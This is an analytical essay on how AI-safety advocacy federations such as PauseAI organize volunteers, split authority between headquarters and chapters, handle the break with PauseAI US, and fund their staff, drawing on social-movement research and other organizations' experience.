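With the higher loss rate, the federation has nearly stopped growing after three years, even though 50 people still join every month. Doubling recruitment to 100 a month would raise the long-run number of volunteers to 1,000. Cutting the loss rate to 3 percent instead would produce a larger increase without any additional recruits.

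After one year, the lower loss rate gives PauseAI only about 40 percent more volunteers, so a group that expects the decisive vote within months should put recruitment first. The difference grows over a longer campaign, and a headcount understates it because volunteers who have stayed for three years know more than those who joined last month.

Real loss rates also vary, because newcomers usually leave faster than veterans. If 25 of each month's 50 new volunteers quit within a few weeks and the others then left at 3 percent a month, the number of volunteers would level off at roughly 830. In that case, the first few weeks would deserve most of the organizers' attention.

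The first conversations take a lot of work. If a trained volunteer can hold four a month, PauseAI would need 50 of them to speak with all 200 applicants in a month. It would make sense to ask members who have been active for only two or three months, since they still remember what confused them.

### Early signs of trouble

A chapter can look healthy until shortly before it closes. Attendance is a poor warning sign because a popular speaker can fill a room even when the organizing team is falling apart. A few simple checks are usually more informative.

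| Sign | How to check | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| The group depends on one leader | Ask who would run the next two meetings if the leader were away | Have someone else run one, with the leader absent |
| Newcomers attend once | Count how many return within two months | Call each of them within a week and offer a specific task |
| Applicants wait too long | Record the days between an application and the first conversation | Train more people to hold these conversations |
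| Nobody new is leading | List everyone who led something for the first time in the past six months | Give a newer member a whole event to run, with a partner |
| A few people work more and more | Ask active volunteers for their rough weekly hours every three months | Drop an activity or give every role an end date |

Dependence on one leader is the most urgent of these, and often the hardest to see, because things run smoothly under a very good leader. The leader knows the password to the mailing list, the name of the lawmaker's assistant and which café will lend its back room for free. Writing these things down helps, but another volunteer also needs to have used them. A chapter could have its leader take an ordinary month off each year, then fix whatever went wrong while the leader is still there to help.

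## Dividing authority between the center and the chapters

A chapter leader who keeps the only password to the mailing list is a nuisance as long as everyone gets along. If that leader quarrels with the national office, the two have to settle who owns the list. A federation has at least six powers to assign, and it is easier to assign them before anyone is angry:

- the name: who owns it, along with the logo and web addresses, and who can stop a group from using it
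- the message: who decides what the federation demands, and who speaks to the press for it
- money: who raises it, who spends it, and how much passes between levels
- leaders: who chooses them and who can remove them
- data: who holds supporters' contact details, and who may write to them
- admission and expulsion: who lets a new group in, and who can make an existing one leave

Chapters with none of these powers can only carry out instructions. If chapters hold all six, nobody can stop one of them from ruining the others' reputation.

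### Entrenched leaders and hidden ones

The German sociologist Robert Michels gave the classic warning about a strong center in *Political Parties* (1911). He studied Europe's socialist parties, above all Germany's Social Democrats, because they believed in democracy and so should have been the least likely to fall under the control of a few officials. He found that they did so anyway. A large party needs full-time staff who understand its rules and accounts. These officials also control its newspaper and funds, and ordinary members are usually too busy or too grateful to challenge them. In time the officials care more about preserving the party, which pays their salaries, than about its original aims. Michels called this the iron law of oligarchy.

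Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash argued in a 1966 article that Robert Michels's "iron law of oligarchy" was not a law. They pointed out that Michels had combined three changes: power passes to a few people, the goals become more moderate, and the organization puts its own survival first. Any of these can happen without the others, and entrenched leaders sometimes become more radical. The outcome depends on conditions such as whether rival groups compete for the same supporters, how much the organization asks of its members, and whether public interest in the cause is rising or falling.

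*Union Democracy* (1956), by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, describes an exception to Michels's law. In the American printers' union, two internal parties competed for decades and regularly voted each other out of office. The book attributes this partly to strong local unions, which predated the national union and kept their own power. Printers also spent much of their free time together in clubs that the union's leaders didn't run. This suggests that chapters with their own money and friendships are a useful check on the headquarters of an AI advocacy federation.

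Doing without formal leaders creates a different problem. The American feminist Jo Freeman described it in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness* (1972), after seeing women's liberation groups reject rules and officers on principle. Freeman argued that every group has a structure, and that an unwritten one favors people who are already friends. They talk between meetings and agree in advance on what to do. Newcomers can't see how the group reached a decision, so they can't challenge it. Journalists also choose women to speak for the group, which never picked them and can't remove them. Freeman's remedies included assigning specific tasks to specific people by an open procedure, making them answer to the group, rotating the jobs, and sharing information widely.

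A federation can have both problems at once. The formal rules at its headquarters may keep the same people in charge, while a chapter in another city depends on whoever is close to its founder.

### Gamson's 53 challengers

In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), the sociologist William Gamson tried to find out which kinds of groups win. He sampled 53 American groups that had challenged a powerful opponent between 1800 and 1945, ranging from unions and antislavery societies to the League of American Wheelmen, a cyclists' group. Many were failures that few people remembered, so the study is less open to survivorship bias than one of famous movements.

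Gamson measured success by whether a group's opponent came to accept the group as a legitimate representative, for example by negotiating with it. He also asked whether the people the group spoke for gained new advantages, such as higher wages or a law, during the challenge or within about fifteen years of its end. Twenty groups won both acceptance and new advantages, 22 won neither, and 11 won only one.

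Gamson called a group bureaucratic if it had a written constitution or charter, a list of members and at least three internal levels. He called it centralized if one leader or a central committee held most of the power. Bureaucratic groups did better than informal ones, centralized groups did better than decentralized ones, and groups with both features did best. Gamson thought formal rules kept a group ready to act and central power helped it settle quarrels. Groups that split into factions seldom won, and centralized groups were less likely to split.

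Other researchers reanalyzed Gamson's data. Jack Goldstone argued in 1980 that organization made no detectable difference to success once he set aside groups that wanted to remove their opponents from power. In his view, the remaining groups mostly succeeded if they kept going, often during a national crisis such as a war or depression. Gamson objected to how Goldstone had reclassified some of the groups. Statistical studies by Homer Steedly and John Foley (1979) and by Scott Frey, Thomas Dietz and Linda Kalof (1992) found that avoiding factional splits and not trying to displace the opponent were among the best predictors of success.

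Gamson's finding about splits has therefore held up better than his finding about centralization. Still, losing may partly cause splits, since people who are losing have more to quarrel about, and fifty-three cases are too few to separate many causes. An AI federation can reasonably conclude that it needs an accepted way to settle disputes, but Gamson's results don't show that a chief executive must settle them.

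### PauseAI's charter

PauseAI has changed its structure a good deal. Before 2026 it was a loose network. An earlier page on its structure described one international legal entity and several national ones, and national groups typically had their own websites and social media accounts. The international leadership team had about twenty members, and a different subset attended each meeting. Freeman's argument applies to a team like this because its decisions can depend on who attends.

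A small group of paid executives has replaced that team, as da Rui and Fournes explain in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*. Maxime Fournes, the chief executive, works with directors for organizing and communications and reports to a board that includes PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma. Senior volunteers and chapter leaders give their views through an advisory council. Much of the decision-making has moved from chat channels to a shared workspace, under the rule that anything not written down does not count.

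The Federation Charter, which PauseAI Global (2026) issued in March, sorts the network into tiers by maturity and accountability. A local group is an informal gathering in a city or country. It needs approval from the leader of its country's chapter, or from the organizing director, before it can use PauseAI's resources or appear on the PauseAI website. A chapter has shown that it can run sustained campaigns and keep a core team together. It gets more support and carries more responsibility for the movement's reputation. According to PauseAI's guidance for national groups, a national chapter also has formal leaders and signs a memorandum of understanding.

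Every chapter adopts the same core values, mission statement, public positions, messaging guidance and code of conduct. Chapters can add to these documents but not contradict them. The center maintains the documents, coordinates international campaigns and protects the brand, and chapters decide almost everything else. Local groups pass requests from regional media to their national chapter, and important national requests go to the communications director.

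Chapters use the name under a license that the center can revoke. The center also plans to own the web domains and social media channels that chapters rely on, so that it can withdraw those too, but it had not finished this work by mid-2026. Da Rui and Fournes want these powers because a fast-growing movement could drift from its purpose or fall under the control of people with other aims. They compare the federation to an octopus, whose arms contain most of its neurons and can respond to what they touch without waiting for the brain.

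This arrangement makes sense for the name and message. A lawmaker in Madrid who hears one demand from the Spanish chapter and another from the French one may ignore both. But the executive now controls the shared tools, the official channels and part of the money, which are close to the resources Michels thought kept leaders in place. If it revoked a chapter's license after the plan was complete, the chapter could lose its name, website and social media accounts on the same day. Chapters would be safer if the center had to give written reasons for revoking a license and people it did not appoint heard the appeal.

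A chapter's own funding is one check on the center. PauseAI offers small grants to national groups but encourages them to raise their own funds, according to its *National Groups*. The French chapter has gone furthest, with more than a hundred paying members and its own payroll. If the center treated it badly, it could leave, change its name and still pay its staff. A new chapter that depends on grants from the center has much less bargaining power.

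The center's own finances are less secure. When a reader asked what would happen to local organizers if the money ran out, Fournes replied that PauseAI had a contingency plan to return to a volunteer-driven structure. Such a plan should cover who would inherit the domains, the supporter lists and the right to license the name. Otherwise volunteers would have to negotiate over them just as the money ran out.

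The center and its chapters need a separate agreement on supporter data. PauseAI is setting up a professional database to record contacts and responses, which will help new chapter leaders see which politicians their predecessors met. But European privacy law treats a chapter with its own legal entity as separate from the center, so the chapter needs a lawful basis to share supporters' details. The simplest solution is to tell people when they sign up that both the chapter and the international body may write to them. Each can then keep a copy of the data, so neither can cut the other off from supporters by changing a password.

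### Who elects whom

Older federations also had central rules and could expel chapters. The American Legion's national executive committee, for example, can cancel a state organization's charter after a hearing. But state organizations elect most of the committee's members, so most of the people who can punish a state organization have to answer to other state organizations.

In PauseAI, authority mostly runs from the center to the chapters. The executive answers to the board, chapters answer to the executive, and chapter leaders advise. Da Rui and Fournes describe no vote by which chapters choose the board or the chief executive. PauseAI's legal form makes this easy, because it has been registered since February 2024 as a Dutch foundation, which by law has no members. The boards of such foundations often fill their own vacancies, although the statutes can give others the right to appoint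 directors.

Funding reinforces the difference. The old federations' chapters sent a share of their dues to the national organization, so national officers who lost the chapters' support also lost income. PauseAI's center raises money from outside donors and passes some of it to the chapters, so it can keep operating without the chapters' support as long as its donors are satisfied.

Fournes at least came up through a chapter, as leaders of the old federations did. PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes* says he directed PauseAI France, whose protests received wide press coverage. He knows what a chapter needs from headquarters. But his successor might come from outside, and under the present arrangement the chapters could only advise on the appointment.

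There are good reasons not to copy the old system in full. An election means little in a chapter where one person does most of the work. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, the British chapter's organizer was running it largely alone about a year earlier. Elections can also make a small federation easy to capture. If every national group had one vote, five people who registered a chapter last month would count as much as the hundred paying members in France.

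A limited version would avoid most of this. Each chapter active for at least a year could send one delegate to an annual assembly, perhaps at the training conference that PauseAI already holds. The delegates might elect two of five board members and vote on changes to the foundational documents. With around fifteen national groups, the assembly would be small enough to meet in one room. The executive would keep control of daily decisions, such as same-day responses to journalists, and chapters would have a way to object without leaving.

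### Two organizations called PauseAI

PauseAI and PauseAI US describe their connection differently, which shows what can happen when organizations share a name before they share rules. In *Holly Elmore*, a short profile from the Future of Life Institute, Elmore explains that she founded PauseAI US after the 2023 open letter because she saw an approach that nobody was trying. In late 2025, PauseAI listed PauseAI US among its national organizations and described itself as a network that had grown from a single country and coordinated those organizations' work globally. Both accounts can be true, but Elmore presents PauseAI US as her own project, while PauseAI presents it as part of a larger body.

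PauseAI US is an American charity, legally separate from PauseAI, with three employees and its own donors and leadership. PauseAI's national groups typically had their own legal entities. But the public couldn't easily tell the two organizations apart, and by 2026 they disagreed about how to treat people who work for AI companies.

Elmore believes it is wrong to work for or defend these companies, and has criticized individuals by name on social media. One AI policy advocate complained of repeated personal attacks, including a comparison to a supporter of slavery, after attending a conference where Anthropic employees were present. Elmore had written that her posts represented the worldview of PauseAI US, so her critics could reasonably treat them as more than private opinions.

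The argument became public in the comments on da Rui and Fournes's appeal for funds, which described PauseAI US as a distinct entity with a different approach. The policy advocate called this description far too brief and refused to donate to PauseAI while the two organizations shared a name. Alvaro Cuba, the development director of PauseAI US, defended Elmore. He argued that it is useful to confront people who join AI companies with the view that their work is wrong, because they otherwise hear mostly praise on social media. Another reader asked why the two organizations were separate. A PauseAI staff member left the question for Fournes, who knew the history better.

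By early September 2026, Fournes had emailed supporters that PauseAI "officially disendorses" the current leaders of PauseAI US, according to *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, a LessWrong post that reproduced the email. Fournes accepted criticism of harmful actions but condemned attacks on people's character as incompatible with PauseAI's commitment to nonviolence. PauseAI had already called personal attacks unethical, whether or not they helped the cause, in *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*.

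One commenter had hesitated to join PauseAI UK because they assumed PauseAI approved of Elmore's methods. Others thought the break was justified but the reasoning was poor, because the public needs to judge whether the head of an AI company can be trusted. A few defended Elmore's harshness and expected ordinary people to be much angrier if AI caused a disaster.

PauseAI's practical reason for the break was stronger than its stated principle. Two organizations that share a name but use incompatible methods will keep confusing supporters, whichever method is better. A federation can ban its officers from making personal attacks without treating harsh words as a form of violence.

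The break also showed how little power the center had. It could withdraw its endorsement, but that did not remove the American leaders or take back the name. Trademark rights apply country by country, and in the United States they come largely from using a name, as PauseAI US had done for years. One commenter would have considered renaming PauseAI itself to escape the association. Another suggested that a funder offer Elmore support for a new organization with a different name if she gave up the old one.

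The separation has left PauseAI without a chapter in the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based. One potential donor who liked PauseAI's strategy had already held back a donation for this reason. American volunteers also have to work out which PauseAI organization they are joining.

A license signed in 2023 might have prevented much of this by setting out who owned the name and what would happen if the two sides fell out. It might also have led Elmore to choose another name. PauseAI would then have had less early publicity, but both sides would have avoided the later confusion. The new charter comes too late for the American case but can still prevent another such dispute. PauseAI should have new chapters sign it before they build a reputation, because a group with donors and press coverage has less reason to accept limits.

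Expulsion also has to be quick and well documented. After an attack on OpenAI's chief executive in April 2026, reporters questioned AI protest groups. Stop AI, a more confrontational group, said it had removed two of its leading figures the previous year, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). A federation that can't show when someone left will struggle to give such an answer.

### Indivisible's missing middle

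Indivisible, an American progressive network, had the opposite problem. Its center had plenty of money and attention but weak ties to its local groups. It began in December 2016 as an online guide in which former congressional staff explained how constituents could pressure their representatives. Within months, thousands of local groups had registered. Most had formed on their own, and many kept their own names.

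The founders then built a national organization with a large professional staff. Theda Skocpol and Caroline Tervo, who had studied such local groups, criticized the result in *Resistance Disconnect*, a 2021 article in The American Prospect. They argued that the national office had raised large sums in the name of a grassroots movement but spent most of the money on its own staff and campaigns. It gave local groups little help connecting with one another within their states, and no elected representatives through whom to influence national decisions.

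These local groups could ignore national instructions, but they had no say over money that donors had given partly because of their work. A local leader who disliked a national campaign could decline to take part, and the national office might never learn why. In the old federations, state bodies would have passed that complaint on to the national leadership.

On the other hand, Indivisible has survived. After the 2024 election it attracted many new local groups, and it helped lead the No Kings protests of 2025. A professional center kept the name and tools available through several quieter years, which a purely local network might not have managed. Indivisible's return doesn't show how many original groups lasted, and some of them might have stayed active with more support. An AI federation could reduce this risk with little effort by publishing how much of its income reaches chapters and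 letting their delegates question the budget.

### Sunrise and its hubs

The Sunrise Movement, a youth climate organization that began in 2017, gave its local hubs unusual freedom to act. Under its founding principles, any three people could take action in Sunrise's name, and they were expected to seek advice from one another rather than permission. This suited a group that wanted to spread fast. After its sit-in at Nancy Pelosi's congressional office in November 2018 brought national attention, hundreds of hubs formed.

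In October 2021, Sunrise's hub in Washington, D.C., said in a statement that it would not speak at a voting rights rally because three Jewish organizations that it described as Zionist were taking part. The statement drew national criticism of Sunrise as a whole. The national organization called it antisemitic and contrary to Sunrise's values, but only after the hub had published it under the shared name.

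*Understanding Sunrise*, a two-part 2022 essay by co-founders Dyanna Jaye and William Lawrence, critically examines the model they had helped design. Staff set national strategy, while hubs had broad freedom to act locally but no vote on that strategy and no strong democratic structure for influencing it. Sunrise thus had a version of the problems that both Michels and Freeman described, with a small national leadership above and loosely organized groups below.

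Sunrise has since restructured its hubs and now emphasizes shared campaigns more. In 2023 it launched a Green New Deal for Schools campaign, in which students press their school districts for cleaner buildings and lessons on climate change. Each hub faces a different school board but can use the same training and demands. With a shared campaign, new hubs know what to work on, though members still need a way to influence which campaign comes next.

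PauseAI's rules are stricter than Sunrise's early ones. This is probably right for AI risk, because one chapter's careless claim about when AI will destroy humanity could hurt every other chapter's credibility with lawmakers. The center can check the few statements that commit the whole federation, without approving every leaflet, and leave chapters to choose their own events, partners and local examples.

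### Who should hold each power

The division below suits a federation with active chapters in several places. A group with only two or three chapters can begin with an appointed board, as long as it commits to starting elections on a set date or when it reaches a set size.

| Power | Who should hold it | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Name and brand | The center owns the name and licenses it. People whom the chapters elect hear appeals. | A chapter that falls out with the others keeps the name, or the center uses the license to silence critics. |
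| Message | Chapter delegates agree on the main demand. Each level speaks to the press about its own work. | Chapters contradict one another, or staff change the demand and volunteers stop defending it. |
| Money | Each level raises and controls some of its own, and a published share passes between them. | Chapters obey whoever pays them, or the center can't afford to help weak ones. |
| Choice of leaders | Members elect chapter leaders. Chapters elect part of the board, which hires the executive. | Leaders choose their own successors, or an informal circle of friends decides. |
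| Supporter data | The chapter and the center both keep copies, with supporters' knowledge and written limits on use. | One departing leader takes the list, or people get so many messages that they unsubscribe. |
| Admission and expulsion | An organizer or nearby chapter admits new groups. The center can suspend a group at once, but elected delegates decide whether to expel it. | A harmful group keeps acting in the federation's name, or the center removes a chapter for disagreeing. |

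## Raising money and hiring staff

Many AI groups depend on a few foundations and wealthy donors, whereas the old federations relied largely on dues. A group's funding sources affect how far ahead it can plan and who can press it to change its aims.

| Source | Stability | Cost of collection | Influence over aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dues | Declines gradually as members leave, faster in a recession | High for each dollar, since someone must keep records and chase lapsed payments | Spread across the members, and strongest where they vote |
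| Small gifts | Rises and falls with the news | Low in a crisis, high in a quiet year | Little from any one donor, though staff may favor whatever alarms people most |
| Foundations | Secure until the grant ends, then sometimes nothing | Low for each dollar, but applications and reports take weeks | Considerable, mainly through the choice of which groups to support |
| Large donors | Depends on one person's wealth and opinions | Very low | Potentially the greatest, and often informal |

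Under American tax law, donors can deduct gifts to a charity, known as a 501(c)(3), but the charity may spend only a limited amount on lobbying. A 501(c)(4) can lobby without limit, but its donors get no deduction. Under the usual spending test, a charity with a budget of $300,000 may spend $60,000 a year on lobbying, and only $15,000 of that on urging the general public to contact lawmakers about a bill. Asking its own members to contact lawmakers falls under the larger limit, and volunteers' unpaid hours don't count toward either one. A group with active members can therefore do more lobbying with tax-deductible donations than a group without members, which has to appeal to the general public.

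### Did foundations tame the civil rights movement?

*Channeling Black Insurgency* (1986), by the sociologists Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert, is the best-known study of how donors affect a movement. They compared Black protest with foundation grants from the 1950s to 1980. Foundations gave little until the protests of the early 1960s and increased their grants as unrest spread. Most of the money went to moderate organizations with professional staff, such as the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, and little reached the more radical groups that had organized much of the protest.

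In *Volunteer Activism and Professionalism in Social Movement Organizations*, the sociologist Robert Kleidman (1994) summarizes their conclusion as a "channeling" effect. The grants helped make the movement as a whole more moderate and contributed to the loss of volunteer activists. Foundations could have this effect without asking radical groups to moderate, just by helping moderate groups grow while the others ran out of money.

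The timing supports part of this argument, since grants that came after the protests can't have started them. It is harder to show that the grants caused the later decline. Protest might have faded anyway after Congress passed the civil rights laws of 1964 and 1965, because much of the remaining work involved lawsuits and voter registration, which needed lawyers and full-time staff. The movement was also dividing over its aims.

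Donors can't always control how their money is used. In 1962, with the Kennedy administration's encouragement, several foundations began paying for voter registration in the South through the Voter Education Project. Some activists suspected the money was meant to draw them away from sit-ins. But in Mississippi, registering Black voters provoked as much violence as any sit-in, and young organizers used the work to build the local network that later hosted Freedom Summer.

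A more recent dispute concerns the NAACP. In *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), the political scientist Megan Ming Francis argued that a small left-wing foundation, the Garland Fund, drew the organization away from its campaign against racial violence and toward lawsuits over education. The historian John Fabian Witt replied that the NAACP's leaders had done much to shape the fund's priorities, and one of them, James Weldon Johnson, sat on its board. A funder can therefore appear to be steering an organization when the organization helped design the grant.

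For AI groups, donors' choice of whom to fund is a more plausible danger than the conditions they attach to grants. A foundation that is uneasy about protests can support research institutes and policy offices instead, and the field will become more moderate even if no federation changes its demand. An organizer who checks only for grant conditions will miss this shift.

### What paid staff do to volunteers

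Scholars disagreed about whether professionals drive volunteers out, do their work for them, or help them do more. Kleidman suspected that all three could happen in one organization. He compared the central organizations of three American peace campaigns, using their archives, interviews, and his own experience as an activist in the third campaign.

The Emergency Peace Campaign wanted the United States to stay neutral as the Second World War approached. SANE wanted to ban atomic tests, and the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign wanted to halt the nuclear arms race. The budgets below are in 1984 dollars.

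| | Emergency Peace Campaign (1936–37) | SANE (1957–63) | Freeze Campaign (1979–86) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest yearly budget | Almost $2 million | $760,000 | $1.3 million |
| Paid staff at peak | 200, national and regional | 12 | 25 national, about 55 in chapters |
| Chapters | Almost 1,700, mostly of one or two people | 175 | 1,800 |
| Volunteers | 3,000 to 4,000 | About 4,000, perhaps up to 7,000 | 45,000 to 72,000 |
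| Main source of money | Wealthy Quaker families | Small contributions | Foundations and large donors |

The 1930s campaign spent roughly $570 a year for each volunteer, while the freeze's national office spent about $22. Some of that gap reflects the different eras, and the freeze's chapters also raised their own money. But Kleidman traces much of it to how each campaign's staff used four means of influence.

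The first is leadership, planning and coordination. Paid staff from existing peace groups started all three campaigns, chose one or two popular goals and gave scattered volunteers something to work on together, which brought in new people. Staff could also drive people away. When members of Congress accused SANE of harboring communists, many volunteers considered its top staff's response timid, and some of them quit.

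Staff also shape strategy and tactics. The 1930s campaign relied on lobbyists, publicists and speakers on national tours, so employees did much of what volunteers might have done. The nuclear freeze campaign began with local ballot measures. Randy Kehler, a staff member, brought the idea from western Massachusetts, where 59 of 62 towns had voted for a freeze in 1980. Volunteers could organize similar votes in their own towns, and early wins encouraged them to work harder.

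Organizational structure is the third means. The leaders of the Emergency Peace Campaign expected the emergency to be short and feared the campaign would compete with their own groups, so they kept control in the national office. When that office closed, every chapter closed with it. SANE and the freeze campaign let chapters run themselves, and many chapters survived the decline of their national offices.

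The last means is how staff raise and use resources, including training and money. The freeze campaign's national office employed two traveling organizers and two coordinators who supported chapters from headquarters. It planned to expand this work but ran short of money, partly because it was enlarging its Washington offices to lobby Congress. Employees who were paid to support volunteers one year could be doing the volunteers' work themselves the next.

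All three campaigns also had trouble with their donors. The Quaker families were unlikely to pay for a long campaign on top of the pacifist groups they already supported. Small donations to SANE almost stopped once the United States had signed a limited test ban treaty. Foundation funding for the freeze fell sharply after 1984, and some critics thought its donors had already pulled it toward conventional politics. Neither SANE nor the freeze got reliable payments from its chapters, which had grown used to free help.

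Kleidman studied three campaigns, too few to show how often each effect occurs, and had little data on how hard volunteers worked or how much they achieved. His analysis is most useful as a set of questions to ask before hiring. For example, a group about to employ a press officer could ask whether this person will replace volunteers by writing every article or support them by teaching ten chapters to write their own. Either choice may be right.

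### Formal structure in the pro-choice movement

Money for staff can also help a group survive after its first enthusiasm fades. In *The Consequences of Professionalization and Formalization in the Pro-Choice Movement* (1988), Suzanne Staggenborg studied 13 organizations that campaigned for abortion rights. Some were formal, with written procedures, a fixed division of work and clear membership rules. Others improvised their arrangements and depended heavily on particular people.

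Staggenborg found that professionals rarely started the movement's organizations or invented its tactics. They became important later, when they made the groups more formal. Formal groups were better at surviving periods when the issue attracted little attention, because paid staff kept the records, raised money and knew what to do next. They also found it easier to work in coalitions, because someone could attend meetings during the day. But formal groups tended to prefer lobbying and lawsuits to disruptive protest.

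As Kleidman notes, Staggenborg also found that professionals could make volunteers more effective and keep them active longer by training and coordinating them. An informal network of reproductive rights groups dissolved in 1984, while the National Abortion Rights Action League, which had become more formal in the 1970s, continued for decades.

Groups that are already healthy may find it easier to raise money and adopt formal procedures, so part of their survival probably had other causes. Abortion rights groups also had opponents who kept winning new restrictions, which gave donors a reason to keep giving. Donors to an AI group may not be prompted so regularly. Still, much of the benefit came from procedures that cost little. A chapter can write down how it handles money and who replaces an absent leader before it can afford any staff.

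### PauseAI's budget

In an undated roadmap from its first years, PauseAI reported that it had about €90,000 in the bank and spent very little because nearly everyone worked for free. It planned to hire an organizing director first, to recruit and support volunteers. With €200,000 it would add a social media director, a video creator and a web designer, and with €600,000 it would add directors for campaigns, press and policy. It would spend larger sums on national chapters only once it had €1.2 million.

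Hiring an organizer first fits Kleidman's findings. The organizing director's many tasks included raising money, but no budget level included a dedicated fundraiser.

By mid-2026 PauseAI had a paid executive team and a serious problem. According to *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, the appeal for funds by da Rui and Fournes, the organization had spent less than $600,000 since 2023 and would run out of money in October. The appeal set out three possible budgets:

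- About $300,000 a year would keep the executive team at work and pay for two training conferences.
- About $1 million would add directors for operations, policy and fundraising, two regional organizers, and useful grants for chapters. PauseAI would also start building chapters in Asia.
- About $3.5 million would pay for five regional organizers instead of two, public affairs staff in places such as Britain and the European Union, a content team, and PauseAI's first paid advertising. Support for chapters would be roughly ten times as large as under the $1 million plan.

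PauseAI had spent less than $200,000 a year on average, so even the lowest budget is at least 50% larger. Hiring professionals made the organization more capable but also more expensive to sustain. A volunteer network can get through a bad year on very little money, but an organization with a payroll of $25,000 a month has to find $300,000 a year to cover it.

PauseAI's largest proposed budget is at least 17 times its past average. Fournes was more than 80 percent confident that ten times the resources would produce a large, effective movement in under two years. PauseAI's results on little money are a good reason to give it more, but weak evidence about growth on that scale. New staff need managers, and hiring the best volunteers may leave their former roles unfilled. A donor could pay for the $1 million plan first and release the rest if chapters grow and new volunteers stay.

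PauseAI does not appear to have published the result of its appeal, so it is uncertain whether the group raised enough to keep its paid team after October. Its fallback was to rely on volunteers again. At least one chapter, PauseAI UK, has separately sought money for staff salaries and other core costs through Manifund, a website where donors can support projects directly.

PauseAI published its appeal with about four months of money left, which is late for a group that depends on grants. A foundation may need much of that time to decide, and good employees will start looking for other jobs before the last month. A group could agree in advance to stop hiring when it has nine months of money left and to start its fallback plan when it has four. A nine-month reserve on the smallest budget would be $225,000, more than PauseAI spent in an average year.

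### Are grassroots groups underfunded?

In November 2026 Gates argued that grassroots groups had received far too little money compared with the rest of AI safety, whether they were charities or could lobby freely. Given its urgency and potential, grassroots advocacy might be the most underfunded part of the field. Gates also thought that a chronic shortage of money makes groups timid, so they pass up opportunities. Outsiders might then see little ambition and conclude that the groups don't deserve more money.

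Gates founded one of these groups and so isn't a neutral judge, but the field does have money. According to Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, perhaps 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide together direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Even if the total is only $200 million, PauseAI's $1 million plan would require just 0.5 percent of it.

Political donors also have plenty of money. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that safety-minded committees had become a major source of campaign money as the midterm elections approached, while their main opponent, Leading the Future, reported no new donations for the previous quarter. Curi (2026) reported on the same surge in *AI safety money floods into political races*. The two sides spent $21.3 million on one New York primary, enough to fund PauseAI's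 executive team for 71 years.

When there are few grantmakers, a whole type of work can go unfunded if most of them share the same doubts about it. They may also have little time to evaluate it. If 60 people direct $200 million a year, each handles more than $3 million on average, and checking a small group with chapters in fifteen countries can take as long as checking a research institute that wants ten times as much.

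One reason grantmakers doubt the value of public advocacy is that public opinion may have little effect on a technical subject, so the money would do more good in research or direct briefings. PauseAI answers that briefings often fail because lawmakers hear nothing from voters. It cites Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament who agreed with its position at a conference in February 2026 but asked for more public support. ControlAI's results suggest that briefings alone can win signatures and debates, but not yet a law that a government opposes.

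New chapters may also mature too late if the time left to slow AI is as short as Gates thinks. This is a stronger argument against founding new groups than against keeping existing ones open, since rebuilding a closed chapter would take even longer.

The most serious objection to funding a movement is that it could do harm. It might become hostile to all technology, attract violent people, or damage the reputation of quieter advocates. Making a smaller grant does little to reduce this risk, because even a small group can cause a major scandal. PauseAI has already lost donations over its quarrel with PauseAI US. A funder can reduce the danger by checking whether a group can discipline its leaders and expel members before looking at its plans for growth.

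Relations with effective altruists, who provide much of the money for AI safety, are also strained. In the discussion of *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, an appeal for donations to PauseAI US, one participant complained that effective altruists no longer want grassroots advocacy and would rather help build AI. A reader who valued PauseAI's work objected to such sweeping claims and doubted that someone making them was open to persuasion. But these donors do not all agree. In a discussion of *Where I am donating in 2024*, a ranking of possible grants put PauseAI US in the top five and the international PauseAI in the next group.

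Many grassroots groups still look for money in the same small community, effective altruism. Humans in Control aims at the broader public, yet it announced its new director on the Effective Altruism Forum because it expected to find donors and volunteers there. This is sensible for a first year, but if several groups do it, they will soon be competing for the same few grants.

On balance, the case for continuing to fund established chapters and their support staff is good, because the sums are small and a network is hard to restart once it closes. Whether to expand very rapidly depends on evidence about retention and leverage that these groups have only begun to collect.

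### Donors whose wealth depends on AI

A large share of the money for AI safety comes from donors who own part of the AI industry. Chen lists employees of the leading AI companies and the OpenAI Foundation, and suspects that two of the field's largest individual donors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, are also heavily invested in AI.

Much more such money may be coming. Alexander Berger, who runs the foundation Coefficient Giving, projected that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy once Anthropic and OpenAI went public (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). That figure covers giving to every cause, including medicine and the arts. Anthropic had completed its listing by late November, according to Chen, so its employees may soon find it easier to give.

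If AI companies lose most of their value, many donors could cut their gifts in the same month, so a group with ten such donors is less secure than it looks. One person who commented on Chen's questions thought this might not matter much, because a crash would also make AI less dangerous and safety funding less valuable. But some activists expect a crash to weaken the companies politically and give organizers their best opportunity. If they are right, groups need to build up savings before the crash.

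The other risk is that a pause would reduce the value of the shares these donors own. A donor may sincerely want AI companies to be careful and still hesitate to fund a campaign to stop them. Many give against their financial interest, but a group that demands a pause should expect fewer wealthy donors than one that asks for safety tests.

A group can protect itself by asking for several years of funding in advance and by selling donated shares immediately. It should also ask donors roughly how much of their wealth is in AI, and count those with the same exposure as a single source when budgeting. To diversify, it needs donors whose income doesn't depend on the AI industry, and ordinary members are the most obvious candidates.

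### What dues can pay for

A member who pays $5 a month contributes $60 a year, so PauseAI would need 5,000 paying members to cover its smallest budget and about 16,700 for the $1 million plan. The real numbers would be higher because a typical American card processor keeps 2.9 percent plus 30 cents of each payment, about 9 percent of a $5 charge, and members would expect part of the money to stay with their own chapter.

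| Yearly budget | Members needed at $5 a month | After card fees | If chapters also keep half |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | 5,000 | 5,500 | 11,000 |
| $1 million | 16,700 | 18,300 | 36,600 |
| $3.5 million | 58,300 | 64,000 | 128,100 |

Charging $60 once a year would cut the fees to about 3.4 percent, though some people who can spare $5 a month will not pay $60 at once. A sliding scale would help more. If one member in ten paid $25 a month and the others paid $5, the average would be $7, and about 3,600 members could cover the smallest budget before fees.

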